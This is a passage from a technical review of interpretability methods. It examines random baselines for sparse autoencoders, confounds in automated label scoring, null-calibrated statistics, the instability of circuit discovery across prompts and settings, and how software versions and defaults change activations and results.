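| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The researchers conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries and that current tests can't establish that features are meaningful.

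No single baseline comes close to the trained dictionaries on every test, and the closest baseline varies from test to test, so "match" is too strong a word. The paper reports 30 comparisons for each measure across layers, models and types of dictionary. Trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, real differences may have gone undetected in some of the other comparisons.

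The baselines are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and sparse probing tests only the encoder. The random directions for the frozen decoder in the table were also drawn to match the spread of real activations. A soft-frozen direction can itself learn. If its cosine with its starting direction is 0.8, it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random one, so each feature can move a long way towards a useful direction.

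A partly trained dictionary can do well on RAVEL, but Chanin's dictionary with random weights in both halves scored only 0.29.

The artificial data in *Sanity Checks* support a stronger criticism, that a dictionary can score well on reconstruction without finding most of the features. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others. All four types of dictionary reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three types only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Reconstruction measures were nevertheless the best at separating dictionaries in Chanin's audit.

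No outside researcher appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of this paper. Its conclusion is limited to a criticism of evaluation methods and is not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Scoring a label without reading it

A label's score should depend on the label's content. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, October 2026) showed that the answer to a fuzzing question can often be worked out from how the software built the question.

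Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 features. Each passage in which the feature fires is 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the marked tokens nearly always include the ninth. In the other passages, the software places marks using a fixed seed, and they almost never fall on the ninth token. Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule ignores the labels, yet it had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read them.

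Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in the non-firing passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which used only the number of marks in a passage and not their positions, scored 0.969. Non-firing passages had 3.6 marks on average, and firing ones had 1.9.

Other pipelines contain different clues. EleutherAI's current software always marks the same position in non-firing passages, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on passages that Chen built with it. OpenAI's simulation data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity only on those five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this clue. SAEBench shows its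 passages without marks, so clues from marks do not affect its interpretability score.

Chen also gives a limit on what such rules can achieve. If $D$ is the total variation distance between the marks in firing and non-firing passages, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap, then no rule based on marks alone can have a balanced accuracy above

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

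One possible repair is to give each non-firing passage the marks from a randomly chosen firing passage of the same length. This makes $D$ 0 and reduces every such rule to guessing. Chen derived this method but did not test it.

A clue in the data does harm only if scorers use it. In most passages the clue and the right answer agree, so the best evidence comes from the few where they conflict. Three language models each judged 16 such passages and mostly gave the right answer. Heap and colleagues' control also suggests that scorers don't rely on clues. Labels for the control did not score well above chance, though they should have if the passages contained similar clues and the scorer had relied on them. But Chen found that scorers did better on features for which the counting rule also did better, so it is still unclear whether scorers use the clues.

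Labels did carry information when Chen removed the position clue. For 49 of the features, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then predicted activations from the labels:

| Scorer | Correlation with the right label | Correlation with another feature's label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
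| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

The best rule based on a single position scored 0.015. These correlations are modest, but they nearly vanish when the labels are swapped, which is good evidence that the scorers were using the content of the labels.

Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored passages, averaging 0.478, but those passages also differed in length and in the mix of firing and non-firing text. The features ranked similarly in the two sets of scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong, and recommends reporting every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

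### What the dead salmon recommends

The experiments with random models, random dictionaries and unread labels all use a harder baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for such baselines in general. It uses the term "dead salmon" only when researchers run their whole analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. In the original brain-scan demonstration, the fault was not correcting for testing thousands of brain locations at once. Such a correction would not help with Heap and colleagues' results, where the scores are far above chance but not far above those of a random network.

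The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ versions of the system that lack the mechanism, known as the null. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 is just enough to reach the usual 5% level.

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on the null baseline it is compared with. Comparing it with the score from a model whose weights are all random tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising everything else tests whether the information was already in those vectors. Shuffling the labels tests whether the score depends on their content. The random-dictionary baselines in *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* test whether two dictionaries agree more than they would by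 chance.

*The Dead Salmons* argues that such tests need not take much computation, because many only require running an existing method on altered activations. Shuffled-label tests work this way, but testing a dictionary against random models means training a new dictionary for each one. The dictionaries in *Sanity Checks* took about 12 hours each on one graphics processor, so 20 of them would take about 240 hours. A few null runs take much less time and can still show that a score is no better than its baseline, though they can't support a p-value below 5%.

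The paper also disputes that better methods will solve the problem without new statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It argues that a test of usefulness needs a null even if features only have to be useful, since a random dictionary may be just as useful for the same task.

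The argument does not apply to exploratory work. A researcher who browses features for ideas needs a null comparison only when using one of those ideas to make a claim about the model.

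## How circuits change with data, prompts and settings

Like a feature's label, a circuit can change with the researchers' choices while the model stays the same.

### From prompts to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. An *edge* carries one component's output to a later component, and the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 of them. To score an edge $e$, researchers take a prompt $x$ and an altered version $x'$ and compute

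$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e$ is the activation the edge carries, and $Y$ measures the output, for instance by how much higher the model rates the right answer than a wrong one. The score is the change in $Y$ when the edge carries its activation from the altered prompt. The circuit consists of the edges whose average scores are furthest from zero.

Exact scores take two runs of the model per edge, or about 65,000 runs for a single prompt on GPT-2. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates every score from two forward passes and one backward pass:

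$$S(e, x, x') \approx (M_e(x') - M_e(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial M_e}$$

The gradient on the right is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. EAP assumes this rate holds for the whole change, which is often wrong. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

The cut-off can turn small changes in scores into large changes in the circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps the 20 edges with the highest scores. Fifteen have high scores, and the last five come from a group of ten with almost equal scores. If the other five in that group score slightly higher on a new sample of prompts, the two circuits share 15 of the 25 edges found in either one, an overlap of 0.6, although no score has moved much.

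### New samples of prompts

In a 2026 study that treats circuits as statistical estimates, Méloux and colleagues measured how much edge scores vary across prompts. On GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would therefore leave a typical error of about 5% for exact scores and at least 10% for EAP, easily enough to reorder edges near the cut-off.

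They then tested whole circuits from EAP-IG on three tasks. One is to complete a range of years with a later year. Another is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. The third is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each task, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the analysis. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between circuits:

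| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
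| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The perfect score for GPT-2 on verb agreement means little, because nearly all the circuits found for it had a single edge. No other case reaches 0.8 under resampling, the level that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

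The averages don't show that rephrasing prompts matters less than sampling them, even though circuits overlapped more under paraphrasing than under resampling. The gap is even wider on the five cases that had both tests, at 0.80 against 0.43. But resampling should imitate the effect of drawing new prompts, and new prompts gave much higher overlaps than resampling did. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under resampling, 15% with new prompts and 16% with paraphrases. Something else must have differed between the experiments, perhaps the starting dataset.

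### New settings on the same prompts

Changing the method can change a circuit more than changing the prompts does. For the later-year task on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one setting of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits had similar errors (0.19 and 0.20) but shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

Part of the disagreement comes from size, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't overlap by more than 0.36. The settings also differed: the larger circuit came from summing each edge's scores and replacing activations with averages, and the smaller one from taking the median and using activations from the altered prompt. A run that summed the scores but used the altered prompt gave 16 edges, all in the larger circuit. Those 16 edges can therefore include at most three from the median run, so switching from sum to median caused most of the disagreement.

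All five settings that used activations from the altered prompt had an error of 0.20, whichever edges the circuit contained, so the nearly equal errors don't prove that both circuits work. An empty circuit would be a useful baseline. If its error were also about 0.20, we could learn almost nothing about the edges from the error.

Some edges recur even when the method changes. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 on the later-year task, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and 7 in more than 80%.

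*Explanation Multiplicity* tried 15,840 combinations of settings for GPT-2 on IOI, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. A rule fixed in advance turned each circuit into a short statement about the model. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers.

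Circuit size also accounts for much of this disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About 35% of the pairs combined a 10-edge circuit with one of at least 100 edges, so their overlap could not exceed 0.1. The statements differed in 73% of all pairs but in 27% of pairs of the same size, compared with 42% for random circuits. The method therefore did better than chance, but it did not reliably identify where in the model the behaviour happens. The sample of prompts had almost no effect in this study, while the choice of output measure had the largest effect of any single setting.

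### A more exact score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the way EAP-IG combines its steps. Let $a_k$ be an activation after step $k$ of $K$, and $g_k$ the gradient there. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, while their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient:

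$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\quad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

The CEAP formula approximates a quantity called *conductance*. The difference matters when an activation moves a lot while the output is ignoring it. This example is adapted from their proof:

| Step | Change in edge A | Gradient for A | Change in edge B | Gradient for B |
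|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge A changes the output by 2/3 and edge B by 1, and CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG scores A at 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, and B at 1, so it ranks the less important edge first. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up.

The proof is about ranking and doesn't cover variance, so the evidence for greater stability comes from experiments. For each of the same three tasks, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, and they tested two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges. However,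 CEAP can't remove all the variation, because even exact scores differ from prompt to prompt.

### Different templates, different circuits

Researchers usually generate prompts from *templates*, sentence frames with slots for names or nouns. To test whether the template affects the circuit, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. In GPT-2, the circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

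In one pair of prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754, with an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. That prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit gave −0.22, meaning the wrong forms got more probability. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt, with a difference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

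Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since nobody can test every template. Strengthening a circuit found on one template might have the opposite effect on another. Training models with mostly zero weights did not clearly help, because as the weights became sparser, overlap rose between unrelated tasks as well as between templates.

These results seem to conflict with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrasing. That figure comes from the version of their study published in 2026, whereas Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint of it for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The methods also differ, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each prompt. If a model uses separate circuits for templates A and B, any two datasets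 split evenly between the templates will give roughly the same average, and so roughly the same circuit. The overlap between datasets would then be high despite the difference between templates.

The prompts also differ. Wu and colleagues' clearest example comes from the verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Some templates for that task are not paraphrases of one another. In the pair above, the verb must agree with the first noun in one prompt and the second noun in the other.

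### Noise or several mechanisms

Two circuits for the same task may differ because the method is noisy or because the model solves the task in more than one way. Overlap alone can't distinguish these, but other tests can:

| Test | Expected with noise | Expected with several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Use more prompts from each template | Differences between templates shrink | Differences between templates remain |
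| Run a circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind | It works about as well | It works much worse |
| Add the edges found only for one kind of prompt to a shared core | Accuracy rises for all kinds | Accuracy rises mainly for that kind |
| Swap activations between kinds of prompt | The output follows the swapped activation | The output often fails to follow it |

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests on a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". They changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They found circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Three samples for each condition in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

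In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different word-frequency bands and 0.39 between circuits from the same band, so most of the apparent specialisation had nothing to do with word frequency. Circuits worked as well on another sample from their own band as on the sample they came from, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017. Edges found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output also followed activations swapped between bands at least 94% of the time.

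A negative result like this means more if the tests can find real differences. To check that they could, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word under one cue and to recall a memorised word under another. The transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The copying experiment could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or differences at particular token positions.

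*Explanation Multiplicity* argues that its circuits were not interchangeable. Agreement between them on which prompts they got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, a third of those circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Circuits that fail at a task will show little agreement whether or not the model has several mechanisms.

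When only the words change, noise and interchangeable routes through the model better explain the differences between circuits. When the sentence frame changes, the evidence favours different mechanisms, but it is less complete. The reversed verb preference comes from one selected pair, and a natural next experiment is to run every template's circuit on every other template. Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which circuits for IOI prompts formed families. The same attention head could keep its general role while carrying different internal signals for different templates. So templates might share a mechanism when it is described broadly as an algorithm, even if they don't share a list of edges.

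The choice of discovery method adds to the uncertainty. When Makou and colleagues made EAP-IG circuits as large as those from ACDC, the EAP-IG circuits had an accuracy of 15% in the model with 160 million parameters and 2% in the largest model. ACDC's circuits scored 88% to 96% on the same models. Much of the published evidence on instability comes from the EAP family of methods, so some of it may describe circuits that performed poorly to begin with.

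### Whether a circuit works

Transfer tests depend on *faithfulness*, a measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warned in 2024 that faithfulness measures were not robust. According to *Explanation Multiplicity*, they found that scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model, so the scores reflected the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. They also found that a circuit could be faithful on average but very unfaithful on individual prompts.

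Wu and colleagues attribute many of these extreme values to dividing the circuit's effect by the full model's effect on each prompt. Suppose the model's effect is 1.00 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's effects are 0.90 and 0.06. The relative errors are 10% and 500%, although the circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt in absolute terms. The average relative error is 255%. Dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect instead gives 0.96/1.01, an error of about 5%. Wu and colleagues prefer this second calculation because discovery methods also average over prompts, but it allows errors in opposite directions to cancel out.

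Makou and colleagues found that many studies keep every outgoing edge from each component in a circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. In the largest Pythia model, keeping these extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points. Including rejected edges in a test can make an incomplete circuit look faithful and can hide differences between circuits.

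### Attribution graphs on retrained dictionaries

Circuits can also connect dictionary features instead of whole components. An *attribution graph* shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output on a given prompt. Some graphs use sparse autoencoders, and others use *transcoders*, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that works across layers and puts whatever its features miss into "error nodes". Every node in such a graph depends on a trained dictionary, so retraining the dictionary could change the graph even for the same prompt.

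Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this using six pairs of TopK dictionaries with different seeds for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li tried to rebuild the graph from one pair using the features of another, either matching features one to one or writing each feature as a combination of several. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and an empty graph would score 0.

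| Part of the first graph | Features used from the second pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One-to-one matches | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Combinations | 0.57 |
| Active features only | Combinations of all features | 0.85 |
| Active features only | Combinations of active features only | 0.47 |

Most of the information about the active features remains after retraining, but it is spread over different features. Much of it is lost when each graph keeps only its own active features, as attribution graphs normally do. The lost information is mostly on features that fell just below TopK's cut-off. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the lost information, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. The loss was almost as large for two dictionaries that started with the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order.

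The cut-off also affects predictions from a single graph. In the public dictionaries that Li tested, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer 74% to 89% of the time. A standard graph misses these changes because it keeps the original list of active features. Updating the list reduced the median error in predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair of layers. But when Li put the predicted strengths back into the model, the standard graph predicted the output better, with an error of 0.146 against 0.285 with the updated list. Newly active features accounted for only 8% of the effect on the output in that test. Features near the cut-off may therefore change the graph much more than they change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

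An unstable graph can still be useful in practice. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of dictionary features to build steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from two random samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. The method averages the directions of many features, so individual edges matter little. This experiment kept the dictionary fixed, so it doesn't show whether the vectors would stay similar if the dictionary were retrained.

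The features a transcoder learns also depend on its training seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two transcoders with different seeds on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the features that appeared in both corresponded to single neurons of the original MLP. Wider transcoders added few new shared features. The most repeatable nodes in a transcoder graph may therefore be ones researchers could have found without training a transcoder. Li's graphs cover only two layers of a very small model. A similar test on graphs that span a whole model would show whether the differences grow or cancel out from layer to layer.

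## How software versions and defaults change results

A software upgrade can change the activations a researcher gets even when the subject model, dictionary and prompts stay the same. For example, the old loader in TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, rewrote a model's weights by default. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the published weights, as Larson explained in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the April release.

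### Same predictions, different activations

The old loader folded and centred the weights. Both changes rely on *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales an activation before the next component uses it. For an activation $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{s} + b$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are lists of learned numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the next step computes $W\,\text{LN}(x) + c$, the loader can add $Wb$ to $c$, then multiply each column of $W$ by the matching entry of $g$, and drop $g$ and $b$ from the normalisation. This is called *folding*, and it leaves the result unchanged.

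*Centring* relies on the subtraction of $\mu$. Adding the same number to every entry of $x$ raises $\mu$ by that number, so the normalised activation does not change. The loader can therefore adjust the weights so that each component's contribution to the residual stream has a mean of zero. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) makes both changes before its analysis, because neither loses generality.

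Suppose the raw activation is (3, 1, 2). Its mean is 2, so the centred version is (1, −1, 0). Before $g$ and $b$ come in, layer normalisation turns both into about (1.22, −1.22, 0), and the rest of the model gives the same predictions. But a dictionary for the residual stream reads the activation before this step. Take a ReLU feature with encoder weights (1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1:

- **Raw activation:** 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the feature fires at 3.
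- **Centred activation:** 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is silent.

Before the ReLU, the two results differ by the activation's mean times the sum of the encoder weights, here 2 × 2 = 4. Features whose encoder weights sum to zero are unaffected, but training a dictionary on centred activations does not push those sums toward zero.

TransformerLens documents the weight changes, but nobody appears to have measured how many real features or published findings they affect. A simple test would be to run one dictionary on both versions of the same activations and compare where its features fire.

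The example applies to models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Llama and Gemma use a different normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would change their predictions.

### Which analyses change

Some analyses give the same answer with either loader. The entries below follow from the algebra and assume a GPT-2-style model:

| Analysis | Does the answer depend on weight processing? |
|---|---|
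| Predicted probabilities | No, apart from rounding |
| Attention patterns and MLP neuron activations | No, apart from rounding |
| Copying a component's activation from another prompt | No, apart from rounding |
| Dictionary features in the residual stream | Yes, through centring |
| Transcoders that read an MLP's normalised input | Yes, through folding |
| Length of residual stream activations | Yes, through centring |
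| Direct logit attribution | Yes, mainly through folding |
| Setting an attention head's output to zero | Yes, through a change to its biases |

In the example above, centring shrinks the activation's length from 3.74 to 1.41. A claim about how activations grow from layer to layer could therefore depend on the loader.

*Direct logit attribution* estimates how much a component raises each token's logit by multiplying the component's output by the weights that produce the logits. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions". Suppose a component adds (1, 1, −2), the final normalisation has scale weights $g$ = (3, 1, 1), and the output weights are (1, 0, 0) for token A and (0, 2, 0) for token B. With the raw output weights, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so B ranks first. Folding $g$ into the weights raises A's score to 3 and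 leaves B's at 2, so A ranks first. Neuronpedia's newer method gives explainer models a feature's top logits, which come from the same kind of calculation, so changing the software that loads the model could also affect feature labels.

The old loader also centred the output weights, which subtracts the same number from every logit. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities and the ranking stay the same, but a statement about the size of a single logit doesn't apply to a model loaded without centring.

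The difference in the last row of the table changes the experiment itself, not just a reading. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a learned constant to the information it moves. The old processing transfers this constant to a bias for the whole layer. If a researcher then sets the head's output to zero, the constant stays in the model, whereas with raw weights it disappears. The same line of code therefore runs a different experiment depending on the processing, and the model's predictions can differ. Copying the head's activation from another prompt avoids the problem, since the constant is the same for both prompts.

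Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading a model restores the old processing. The call edits the weights in place, and undoing it requires reloading the model. Within a notebook, activations saved before the call may therefore not be comparable with those saved after it.

### Old names and new names

A *hook point* is a named place in the model where software can read or edit activations. TransformerLens 3.0 renames many of them. For instance, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream before the first layer, becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`.

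The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about the old names. According to the migration guide, they still work on a newly loaded model. According to the page on compatibility mode, they work only after a call to that mode. If the guide is right, a researcher who updates only the loading line gets a script that runs without errors but reads raw activations. If the other page is right, the script should stop at the first old name, which would at least reveal the problem. Requesting one old name from a newly loaded model would show which page is correct.

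Compatibility mode also has a setting that restores the old hook names but leaves the weights unprocessed, so a script that uses an old hook name did not necessarily read centred activations.

Weight processing matters when using published dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists the dictionary containing the "version" feature, number 4486, under its old hook name, which specifies the location but not the weight processing. The dictionary probably needs centred activations, because its creators supplied a tutorial for using it with TransformerLens when centring was the default.

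The same hook name can also refer to different quantities in different models. In most models, `hook_attn_in` gives the residual stream before the attention step normalises it. In OLMo 2, whose layers apply normalisation at a different point, it gives the residual stream after attention. A researcher who compares two models using hooks with the same name may therefore be comparing different stages of the computation.

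### Training a dictionary with SAELens 6

SAELens is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. piwheels' *sae-lens* page dates version 6.0.0 to 14 July 2025. The SAELens migration guide lists two changed defaults for JumpReLU dictionaries. The bandwidth rose from 0.001 to 0.05, and the starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

The bandwidth controls which values a feature's threshold learns from. A tiny change in the threshold usually switches nothing on or off, so the exact gradient is almost always zero. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient, based only on values within half a bandwidth of the threshold. At the start of training, that range is 0.0005 to 0.0015 with the old defaults and −0.015 to 0.035 with the new ones. A value of 0.02 can therefore influence the threshold from the first step only under the new defaults. SAELens changed the defaults to make dictionaries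 respond more during training.

Version 6 also reorganises the configuration file, so researchers have to rewrite old training scripts. They can easily copy the values a script set explicitly and miss those it left to the defaults, in which case the new script will train a different dictionary without warning.

The library no longer supports some old training recipes. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a post from 2024, introduced the GPT-2 collection that includes feature 4486. Its author used ghost gradients, a method for reviving dead features, and started the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations. Version 6 of the library removes ghost gradients and always starts that bias at zero. Repeating the recipe exactly would require an older version or custom code.

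SAELens explains these changes but doesn't compare dictionaries trained before and after them, so their effect on features is unknown. A team could measure it by training dictionaries from several seeds with each set of defaults, then checking whether dictionaries trained with different defaults agree less than those trained with the same defaults.

Software upgrades can also affect dictionaries that are already trained. Version 6.12.3 of SAELens (2025) fixed how the library converts older TopK dictionaries when loading them. Someone who loaded one of these with an earlier 6.x version may have studied an incorrectly converted dictionary, even though the saved file was correct. The release note gives no estimate of the error.

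### Bugs behind published work

A bug in the ghost gradients of the 2024 GPT-2 collection is the best-documented case of a software fault changing a published conclusion. The method should have given a dead feature a temporary strength of $e^u$, where $u$ is the encoder's output before ReLU, but the code computed $e^{\text{ReLU}(u)}$. For $u = -2$, the intended value is about 0.14, and it rises as $u$ rises. The faulty value is 1 for every negative $u$, so it provided no gradient to move the encoder towards making the feature fire.

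The original post had credited ghost gradients for the low number of dead features. Within a day, a reader reported a bug in the ghost gradients implementation, and the author ran new experiments. The dictionaries were still good. However, the later layers had few dead features mainly because the author had also halved the dictionary size, from about 50,000 features to 25,000. Changing both at once had hidden the bug. The author corrected the explanation and found that a working version of ghost gradients could reduce dead features further.

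Other cases have a clear cause but no measured effect on a finding. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change in version 4.54 of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most researchers use to run open models. Layers of Llama and Qwen models had returned a tuple, a list-like object with the activations as its first item, but after the update they returned the activations directly.

Interpretability code often takes item 0 of a layer's output. In the old version, this item held the activations for every text in the batch, but in the new version it can hold only those for the first text. The program may still run without an error because these are valid numbers. Dumas reports silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't name the experiments or say how much their results changed.

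OpenAI's 2023 neuron labels are also based on slightly wrong activations. According to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a machine-written summary of the project's code page, OpenAI used a faulty version of GELU, the function that GPT-2 applies to its neurons, and the resulting discrepancies are minor. Large changes to the labels are therefore unlikely, but confirming this would require rerunning the explainer and scorer on corrected activations.

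Changes in how software prepares text can also affect results. TransformerLens normally adds a start token to each text, even for models that never saw one in training, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, according to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*. The library's *Releases* page records that this default was switched off for Bloom models in version 2.9 and for Qwen models in version 2.11. Without the start token, the first real token occupies the resting position and every later token moves one position earlier. A feature that seems to fire on the first word of a text could be responding to that position instead.

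Version 2.15.1 also corrected how the library encoded token positions in Llama models. Earlier releases in the series had made several other models behave more like their originals. The release notes do not list any findings that changed as a result.

### Copies of a model and the original

Such corrections were necessary because older versions of TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside the library. This gave researchers the same names and tools for each model, but every copy could differ slightly from the original. NNsight, another library, attaches to the Hugging Face version directly, so it keeps that version's exact behaviour. It also keeps that version's inconsistent names and any changes Hugging Face makes, such as the one that caused the tuple problem.

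Dumas built nnterp to reduce it. The library adds uniform names to NNsight and runs tests each time it loads a model, checking, for example, that outputs have the right shape and that interventions change them. These tests caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. TransformerLens 3.0 has since moved to a similar design, which wraps the original Hugging Face model in an adapter for its model type.

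Dumas doesn't measure how far TransformerLens and NNsight disagree. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, an announcement of Neuronpedia's interp-engine, reports comparing more than 50 models with Hugging Face and other interpretability software. The comparison revealed several incorrect outputs in the other software, which Lin's team helped fix. Lin doesn't name the programs or say how large the errors were, but the comparison scripts are public, so researchers can run them on the model they study. The missing experiment would repeat the analysis of a published circuit or set of features in each library.

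### Numerical precision

Even correct software rounds numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that 16-bit formats such as BF16 have larger rounding errors than 32-bit FP32. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so 2.001 and 2.000 are the same number in BF16. If two features with these strengths are candidates for the last place in a TopK dictionary, rounding creates a tie, and their strengths no longer determine which one is chosen.

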